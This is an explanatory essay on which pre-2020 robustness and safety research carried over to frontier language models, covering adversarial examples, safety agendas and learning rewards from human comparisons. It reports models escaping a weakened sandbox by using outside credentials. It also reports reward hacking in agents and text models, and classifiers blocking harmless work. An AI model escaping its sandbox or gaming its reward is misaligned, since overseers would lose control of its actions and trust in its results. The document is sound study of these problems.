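# Which robustness and safety research from before 2020 carried over to frontier language models

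## Robustness and safety research before 2020, and how language models are built now

Robustness research in machine learning is the study of how models behave when their inputs differ from those their developers prepared for, either by accident or because an opponent chose them. Safety research overlaps with it but is broader, covering how to keep systems from causing harm their designers didn't intend. Both fields took their modern shape in the 2010s, when researchers worked with image classifiers, small text models, and programs that played video games or steered simulated robots. Attention has since moved to large language models, which respond to text with text and increasingly operate computers as well. The most capable of these, called frontier language models, come from a few large developers. Only part of the older work went into them. Identifying that part requires a basic understanding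 of what the earlier researchers built and measured, and of how developers now build and release language models.

### Classifiers and agents

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write an image classifier as $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$: $m$ pixel values go in and one of $k$ labels comes out. On the way the network computes a score $z_i$ for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

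$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

The loss measures how wrong that answer is. It is usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with a small change to each weight. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the input pixels while the weights stay fixed, which ordinary training doesn't use but an attacker can.

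Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of correct labels. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a number, the reward $R(s,a)$. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The designer writes the reward function, and much of the safety literature is about how that function can differ from what the designer wanted.

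The experiments were small by present standards. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship and frog. ImageNet, the largest of the three, has more than a million photographs in its standard version. For agents, researchers used physics simulators and the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari games. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot steers to a goal while keeping out of unsafe areas. Gridworlds were the simplest environments. In the ones Leike and colleagues built, the agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In several of them it gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell, and by default it loses one point for every step. A second, hidden score records whether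 the agent behaved as the designers intended.

Leike and colleagues chose such bare environments because they make the learning problem easy and leave few other explanations for a failure. They left out interpretability, formal verification, reward learning and the oversight of hard-to-judge work because these are harder to express on a grid, not because the researchers considered them unimportant.

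### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an opponent chooses in order to make a model fail. In the classic case, it is an ordinary image plus a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the model's output $f(x+r)$ equal $l$ while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until the model output $l$.

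"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that small, chosen distortions caused errors in every network tested. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a varied set of photographs as ostriches after distortions that left them looking unchanged, though it had recognised the originals correctly. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51 per cent, while chosen distortions about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Distortions built against one small network also made another misclassify 20.3 per cent of images, while somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. This error rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent between different pairs of models, but the effect persisted even when the two networks had learned from separate halves of the data.

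In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of pixel values even though the limit on each one stays the same. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with invented values of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the score rises by about 3, enough to multiply the label's odds by about twenty.

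The account came with a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient with respect to the input:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the change to the image. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error rate was 87.15 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it, but their method for finding each example was slow, and the fast method made such training practical.

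The attack has held up better than the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of the network's linear regions, more than a path in a random direction does, and treats this as a refutation of the explanation. That may be slightly too strong, since a function can bend many times and still stay close to a straight line, but the simple picture of one linear region around each image is wrong. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the same puzzle.

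### An agenda for accidents

Adversarial examples presuppose an opponent. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, where nobody wishes any harm and the design is at fault. They wanted to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligent machines and towards problems on which one could run experiments, and they listed five, each with a fictional robot that cleans offices:

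- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because the shortest route runs through it, and nobody should have to write a separate rule for every vase.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot must treat sweet wrappers and lost phones differently on the strength of occasional feedback.
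- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues attributed side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective, and the need for scalable oversight to an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift could cause trouble even with a correct objective, if the data was poor or the model was too weak to learn from it. The paper also proposed remedies, such as penalizing an agent for its overall impact on its surroundings. "AI Safety Gridworlds," published the following year, turned several of the problems into tests.

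Much of this literature came from company researchers, although people often call it academic. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had three authors, all at Google, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight, all at DeepMind. *Intriguing properties* had seven, four of them with a company affiliation. *Concrete Problems* came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The work was academic in that researchers published openly, used public datasets, and trained models small enough for other groups to retrain.

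### Making a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again. In a narrow sense, the model is a classifier whose labels are the vocabulary. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses the same loss as before, with the token that actually came next as the correct label. The training set can be so large because nobody has to label it by hand. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the data sources in general terms as the public internet, material from partner organisations, and what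 users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

A pretrained model continues text, which often doesn't help someone who has a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar properties of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, stops after a two-sentence answer.

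That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue with the next-token loss on examples of good answers, so that the model learns the format of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses and steers the model towards the better of two. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. Reinforcement fine-tuning, the newest method, rewards the model on tasks whose results software can check, such as many mathematics problems. In the older work's terms, the language model is the policy and its written response is the action.

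Developers do not publish full details of how they train their models. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.7 was pretrained and then given substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant in line with the company's "constitution", a document describing the values Anthropic wants the model to have. These summaries change little between releases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, heads his notes on the latest one "The Usual Model Training Summary".

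### What surrounds the model in use

The public seldom uses a language model without added safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which identify exchanges to block. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block tasks such as writing software exploits and most biology research, and an older, less capable model answers instead.

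This outer layer can change what a user gets as much as a new round of training. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and about the same as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report accompanying their release, acknowledges that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless work out of caution. In its own early testing of version 5.2, the company counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks, and it described the protection as equally robust.

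OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* similarly distinguishes safety training of the model from measures in the product around it, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and limits on network access. Another such measure is monitoring, in which people or programs look for misconduct in what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on how well monitoring works, including when a model tries to evade it. It also covers tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

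### The two settings compared

| | Typical research system before 2020 | Frontier language model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One narrow task: label an image, win a game, reach a cell | Open-ended: answer, write, program, operate a computer |
| Output | A label from a fixed list, or one of a few actions | Text of any length, and actions through software |
| Training data | A public, labelled dataset, or a simulator | Trillions of tokens, mostly undisclosed, then examples, preferences and rewards |
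| Who trains it | A research group, in a university or a company | A large developer, which sells access |
| Who attacks it | Usually researchers, with full access to the weights and a stated limit on changes | Users, authors of text that the model reads, and testers, often without access to the weights |

The last row shows an important difference in threat models. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In the image research it could fit on one line, for instance that no pixel's value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, so researchers needed a limit that kept the picture recognisably the same. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because the developer wants the model to give no harmful answer whatever the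 input.

Success has become harder to measure as well. A misclassification is a matter of comparing two labels, whereas somebody has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers commonly give that job to another language model, and Rando and colleagues note that such judges fall short of human judgement and are themselves open to attack. The gradient loses some of its force too: one can brighten a pixel by a hair, but there is no word that is a hair away from "cat". By their account, people writing prompts by hand still find worse failures than automated search does. (Many current models also accept images, so for anyone who holds the weights the old pixel attacks are not altogether out of place.)

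Language models now work in settings closer to those that earlier research on accidents was concerned with. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected systems that only give recommendations to have limited power to do harm, and worried more about systems that act. Early language models were of the first kind, but current ones act. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials placed outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

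## What it means for a research line to transfer

A research line is a series of papers that share a problem, a family of methods and a way of measuring success. It transfers when developers of frontier language models reuse part of it in training, deploying or testing those models, provided they got that part from the line, directly or through later papers. Developers seldom reuse a whole line. They may keep a question but none of the answers to it, or keep a test designed for a system that is no longer used. The problem, methods, findings and evaluation practices therefore need to be judged separately. Developers may reuse each one unchanged, adapt it or drop it, and sometimes the public evidence doesn't settle which.

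### The four parts

A problem is a kind of failure, plus a threat model if there is an attacker. It carries over when developers try to prevent or measure the same failure in current models. The problem must be specific enough for anyone to check whether developers still work on it. "An attacker makes the model mislabel an image by changing each pixel by up to 8/255" meets this standard, but "the model misbehaves on odd inputs" is too vague. If the failure stays the same but the attacker gains new abilities, the problem has carried over in altered form.

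A method is a procedure with definite steps. It carries over when developers use the steps that distinguish it from earlier procedures, for the same purpose, on a network of any size. The distinctive step in the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is using only the gradient's sign. A developer who computes gradients for some other reason is not using that method.

A finding is a general claim about how models behave. For example, Szegedy and colleagues found that distortions built to fool one network often fool another. A finding carries over when tests on language models confirm the corresponding claim, which in this case would be that a jailbreak written for one model works on others. Researchers can test this without adopting anyone's attack or defence.

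An evaluation practice is a dataset, metric, or rule of conduct used to decide whether something works. One such rule is to attack a defence with full knowledge of its design. A practice carries over when developers or their testers report results obtained with it, even if they drop the environment it was introduced in. For instance, a developer could evaluate a model with a score it can't see, as Leike and colleagues did with agents in their gridworlds, without using a grid.

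Any of these four can reach a company through the researchers it hires. Nicholas Carlini published an influential paper with David Wagner in 2017 on evaluating the robustness of neural networks, and the paper by Rando and colleagues now lists him at Anthropic. His presence makes it more likely that robustness work at Anthropic builds on the earlier literature. It doesn't show which parts of that literature the company uses, since people often change subjects when they change jobs.

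### Citation, reinvention and borrowed names

Citation counts are an unreliable measure of transfer because researchers cite papers they don't use and use ideas without citing their source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured uncited use in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*. They searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to one discovery, and counted the papers that used such a phrase without citing the work that introduced the discovery. They found 343 topics with these hidden citations. The founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, and the 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source.

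The average covers only topics that had hidden citations, and Meng and colleagues warn that dividing a topic's count among individual papers is imprecise. Still, "adversarial example" is the kind of phrase that researchers use without citing a source. A ranking by citations would probably understate the influence of the ideas that language-model developers have absorbed most thoroughly.

Two groups can also arrive at the same idea separately, so similarity alone doesn't show that one line of research came from another. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from an agent's behaviour, looks very much like fitting a reward model to human comparisons. Yet Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found little mention of it in the literature on RLHF. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that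 led to a stable version of RLHF.

Citations are easily omitted, so a missing citation doesn't prove reinvention. Showing lineage requires positive evidence: a citation where the method is described, people in common, or an arbitrary detail that two groups would hardly have chosen independently. Separate vocabulary and different choices wherever the choice was free are evidence of reinvention. Without either kind of evidence, one can claim only a resemblance of unknown origin, which does not count as transfer.

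A shared name is even weaker evidence that a research line transferred. Rando and colleagues explain that machine unlearning began as the exact task of removing one data point's influence, so that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that never saw it. Exact solutions exist for that task. For language models, researchers now use the word for removing knowledge of a whole subject, such as bioweapons, which may be spread over any number of documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) uses it in this newer sense when it lists "targeted unlearning of specific knowledge after training" among common safeguards. The newer task only loosely resembles the original, and the exact solutions don't apply to it because nobody can list the data points to remove. The old test, which compares the result with a model retrained without the data, is also too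 expensive.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence that a developer uses a method comes in four grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | A developer says it used the method in a released model | How well the method works, and whether later versions keep it |
| Production test | A developer's paper tests the method on a production model | Whether the method went into the product |
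| Outside application | Other researchers apply it to open models, whose weights anyone can download | Whether any frontier developer uses it |
| Citation only | Papers mention the earlier work | Whether anybody uses it at all |

Many claims fall between grades. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed monitoring systems that begin with activation probes, low-compute classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. This would count as stated use if it came from the two companies, so it needs checking against their own documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both Anthropic and Google belong, calls certain safeguards "common", which describes the industry but doesn't show that any particular model uses them.

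A developer's statement that it uses a method applies only to a named version at a given date because, as Rando and colleagues point out, developers update closed models silently. The statement also doesn't show whether the method helps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items and found none that let outsiders reproduce its tests of the safeguards built into its model.

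The order of evidence is different for findings. If the question is whether a claim about image classifiers also holds for language models, a controlled experiment that other groups can repeat on an open model is better evidence than a developer's assurance about a model nobody else can inspect.

A model can show the effects of a method that its developer never applied, because developers often train one model on another's output. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "hidden heritage" problem, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a model's style of refusal comes from its own developer's work or from an upstream system.

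### What silence can and cannot show

Many system cards do not mention a given older method, but the developers may still use it.

Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), sets out a test devised by Timothy McGrew. Suppose the event did happen. How probable is it that the author noticed it ($n$), that the author then recorded it ($r$), and that the record survived and reached us ($s$)? The product $nrs$ approximates the chance that we would have a mention, so the chance of silence is $1-nrs$. If the event did not happen, silence is almost certain. For somebody who starts out evenly divided, Bayes' rule gives

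$$P(\text{did not happen}\mid\text{silence}) \approx \frac{1}{1+(1-nrs)}$$

With all three probabilities at 0.9, silence moves the reader from 0.5 to 0.79. With all three at 0.67, the result stays below 0.6.

For system cards, $n$ and $s$ are high, because the writers can ask their colleagues and the company publishes the card. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on $r$, the chance that a company which used the method would report it. Suppose a card doesn't mention the method, and take invented values of $n=0.95$ and $s=1$. If $r$ is 0.95, the reader's probability that the company didn't use the method rises from 0.5 to 0.91. It rises to 0.66 if $r$ is 0.5, and to 0.55 if $r$ is 0.2.

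The transparency index gives some idea of how large $r$ is. Only about half of the companies disclosed their training stages and what each stage optimises, fewer than in earlier editions, and this information is less detailed than whether a company used a particular technique. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, probably in part because the indicators became harder to meet. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 and left nine unchanged. The differences between companies are more useful for estimating $r$. On the five indicators about safeguards built into the model, Anthropic and OpenAI each met four, Google met two, and Meta and xAI met none. Silence from Meta is therefore much less informative than silence from Anthropic.

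Companies also know things they haven't got round to publishing. When the organisers of the 2024 edition asked for reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This included both things they did and things they didn't do, such as using human labour to create training data.

What a developer's silence implies also depends on its motives. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models a speaker who would like the audience to believe a claim but is penalised for saying anything false. If such a speaker is well informed and stays silent, the claim is probably untrue. In an experiment, 325 people judged a politician who ignored a question, and the model's predictions closely matched their average judgements. By this reasoning, a company's silence about a safeguard that would make it look good is evidence against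 the safeguard's use. However, the model omits trade secrecy, and a developer may stay silent about a safeguard that works to keep competitors or attackers from learning how it works.

Even when a developer stops reporting something, it may still be doing it. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although it certainly still used compute. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that the safety wording in open models' cards depends more on who developed the model than on its technical traits, so the fair comparison is with the same company's earlier cards. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, audited 14 image and video generators and found that several popular systems had no public card, but it explicitly declined to treat missing documentation as missing safeguards.

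If one card doesn't mention a method, then, that supports only a verdict of "no public evidence of use". A verdict of "dropped" needs stronger evidence, such as a developer saying that it abandoned the method or describing what replaced it. Without such a statement, several companies that normally report such things would all have to leave the method out despite having good reason to advertise it.

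### Three hard cases

Adversarial training still aims to train a model on whatever breaks it, but the threat model is different for language models. Image researchers trained on the most damaging change they could find within a stated limit. Attacks on language models have no such limit, and according to Rando and colleagues, developers train the models against attacks already known to succeed. Google hardened Gemini this way, and OpenAI did the same for its Atlas browser. Both the method and the problem have therefore carried over in altered form. The old robustness figures have not, because they describe resistance to every change within the limit, while the new ones describe resistance to the attacks that somebody thought to try.

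Some methods began inside the companies that later sold products built with them. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before anyone used it to train a chatbot. This still counts as transfer because the method moved from one kind of system to another, even though it didn't move from a university to a company. A technique that a company first devised for its language models doesn't count, even if it looks academic, because it has no earlier setting to transfer from. Transfer within a company is easy to document, but a company also has reason to credit its own research for its product, so a retrospective blog post is weaker evidence than a description of how the model was trained.

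In the third case, researchers keep a method's mathematics but stop using its original output. Gradient attribution measures how strongly a classifier's score depends on each pixel, and researchers used to display the result as a heat map. If a developer drops the heat map and applies the same derivative to units inside a language model, the method has carried over in altered form, but the practice of inspecting heat maps has not. The inherited idea is to use a derivative to measure how much each part contributes to the output. Using gradients is not enough to show transfer, because all neural network training uses them.

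Mathematics can also transfer without the assumptions that justified it. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, where a designer can state exactly what success means and often compute the best possible behaviour. Models of human preference offer no such optimum. Developers reuse the equations as a method, but the guarantees that came with them, which are findings, did not transfer.

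### Whether everything transfers

Whether a research line has transferred depends on how broadly it is described, so allowing a verdict of "altered form" could make it impossible for any line to fail. If adversarial training is described as "making models cope with difficult inputs", then every line in machine learning has transferred at that level of description, whereas none has if transfer requires the same code with the same value of $\epsilon$.

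The remedy is to choose the level of generality before looking at the evidence. A reasonable choice is what each original paper claimed to add to earlier work. For Goodfellow and colleagues, we would look in later systems for their fast attack and their explanation of adversarial examples, not for adversarial examples in general. To classify a research line as "altered", we must also name what changed and which distinctive part survived. Unlearning fails that test because nothing specific to the exact procedure is left.

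This standard will miss some real influence. Many researchers learned from work on image classifiers to distrust any defence that only its inventors had tested, and some of that distrust surely reached the companies without being documented. But if an attitude left no trace in a procedure, test or publication, nobody can tell whether it came from the older research or from ordinary caution.

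## Learning rewards from comparisons, from simulated robots to language models

Learning from comparisons trains a model towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People choose between pairs of outputs, one network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another. By 2017 researchers had made this work on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it on a language model that it sold to customers. The models from that work are long out of date, and developers have since changed parts of the procedure.

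### From a choice to a reward

For a language model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy, here the language model, produces two or more outputs for the same input.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After thousands of such choices, researchers train a reward model, a network that gives each output a number, so that preferred outputs tend to get higher numbers.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.
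5. The improved policy can then supply fresh outputs for people to compare.

The third step needs a rule that turns two numbers into a predicted choice. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the softmax function with two labels, and the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

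Training the reward model minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the recorded pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the reward model scores $A$ 1 point higher than $B$. The loss is 0.31 if the person also chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$. With a gap of 2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, so a mistake adds more to the loss when the model is more confident. If 73 of every 100 people shown the pair choose $A$, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The formula can't distinguish a mild preference that everybody shares from a strong one that a quarter of people reject.

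Christiano's group found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, although a score out of ten would seem to give more information per question. In an early version of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy improved and the labellers got used to better text.

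### Earlier work on preferences

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, in a statistics paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Search engines later used related techniques to order their results, learning from explicit judgements or users' clicks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) names this work on learning to rank as the source of its reward modelling.

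Reinforcement learning from preferences took shape around 2011 and 2012. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method for learning policies from preferences in 2011 and a version that selected its own queries in 2012. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons between stretches of behaviour, and Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, also learned a reward function from a human trainer.

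According to Christiano and colleagues, these systems handled only small problems. Akrour's group worked with small discrete worlds or machines with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group tested its method on simulated answers. TAMER's tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues claim only to have scaled the existing approach up to deep networks and much harder behaviour.

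### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an actor's behaviour instead of from people's choices between outputs. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the method assumes that the actor behaved optimally or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a robot shouldn't adopt the inferred reward as its own. For example, a robot that did so after watching people get coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself.

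They instead proposed a two-player game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The robot keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it by watching the human act, so the human has a reason to teach.

In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to a human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her $\theta$ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot starts with every $\theta$ equally likely and assumes she is acting as she would alone, it will conclude that she favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth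 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so doing what would be optimal alone is not the best way to teach the robot what she values.

Learning from comparisons requires less of people than learning from demonstrations, because they needn't be able to do the task. For example, people can judge a video of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, even though they can't demonstrate how to control it. The two approaches are closely related. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a person picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, which is also the assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues described their method as the special case of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences.

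Little of either line of research appears in the procedure that carried over to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers write sample answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. This is a kind of teaching, but the model simply imitates the answers, and no algorithm uses them to infer a hidden reward. The reward model outputs a single number and does not represent a probability distribution over what people might want.

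In 2023, Lambert and colleagues called for work to scale inverse reinforcement learning to open-ended conversation. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, is evidence that researchers are interested in the topic, but not that any released model uses the method.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano's group trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. They could then train an agent on human choices alone, score it on the hidden reward, and compare it with an agent trained directly on that reward. They also blacked out the on-screen score in the games, because an agent could have inferred the reward from it.

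Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and marked one as better, called it a tie, or said they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each robotics task used 700 human answers and each Atari game used 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. The agent trained while the answers came in.

The group averaged several reward models and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most, although in some tasks choosing clips this way did worse than choosing them at random. They also assumed a one-in-ten chance that a person answers at random, which capped the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent.

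With 700 answers, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, though training was less stable. The researchers also tried an artificial judge that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. With 1,400 of its answers, agents did slightly better than those given the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. In one task, with a robot called Ant, human answers worked much better than artificial ones. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint.

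The Atari results were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 artificial answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary training. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a good deal but never caught up. Human answers usually did about as well as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse. They did better on the driving game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat the one trained on the true reward. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

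The method also taught behaviour that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the authors made themselves in under an hour. On the standard tasks, each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so the exact rankings should be treated with some caution.

One failure came up again with language models. In one experiment, the artificial judge gave all its feedback at the start of training, so the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, repeating the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

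### First attempts with text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Labellers picked the best of four outputs instead of comparing two, so the loss used a softmax over four rewards. Offering four options yields more information for the time labellers spend reading each prompt.

In two of the tasks, which were about style, the model continued a passage from a book. Labellers picked the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Training on another 15,000 choices made no clear difference. For cheerfulness, labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time over one trained with an automatic classifier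 of positive and negative reviews.

Summarization went wrong because the model learned mostly to copy. After training on 60,000 labels, it produced summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. But it copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news, choosing which sentences to copy and skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers liked its summaries slightly less than those from an even cruder method, which copied the first three sentences of the text.

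Copying keeps a summary accurate. The authors checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But that doesn't explain why labellers would rank copied sentences above a competent human summary. The authors suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick test of accuracy. Any two authors picked the same best output about 60 per cent of the time, but authors and labellers agreed only around 40 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 per cent. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Using the same labellers to evaluate the result, a practice the authors call "perilous", couldn't have exposed the problem.

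In an even starker case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the model writing fluent English. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it finished.

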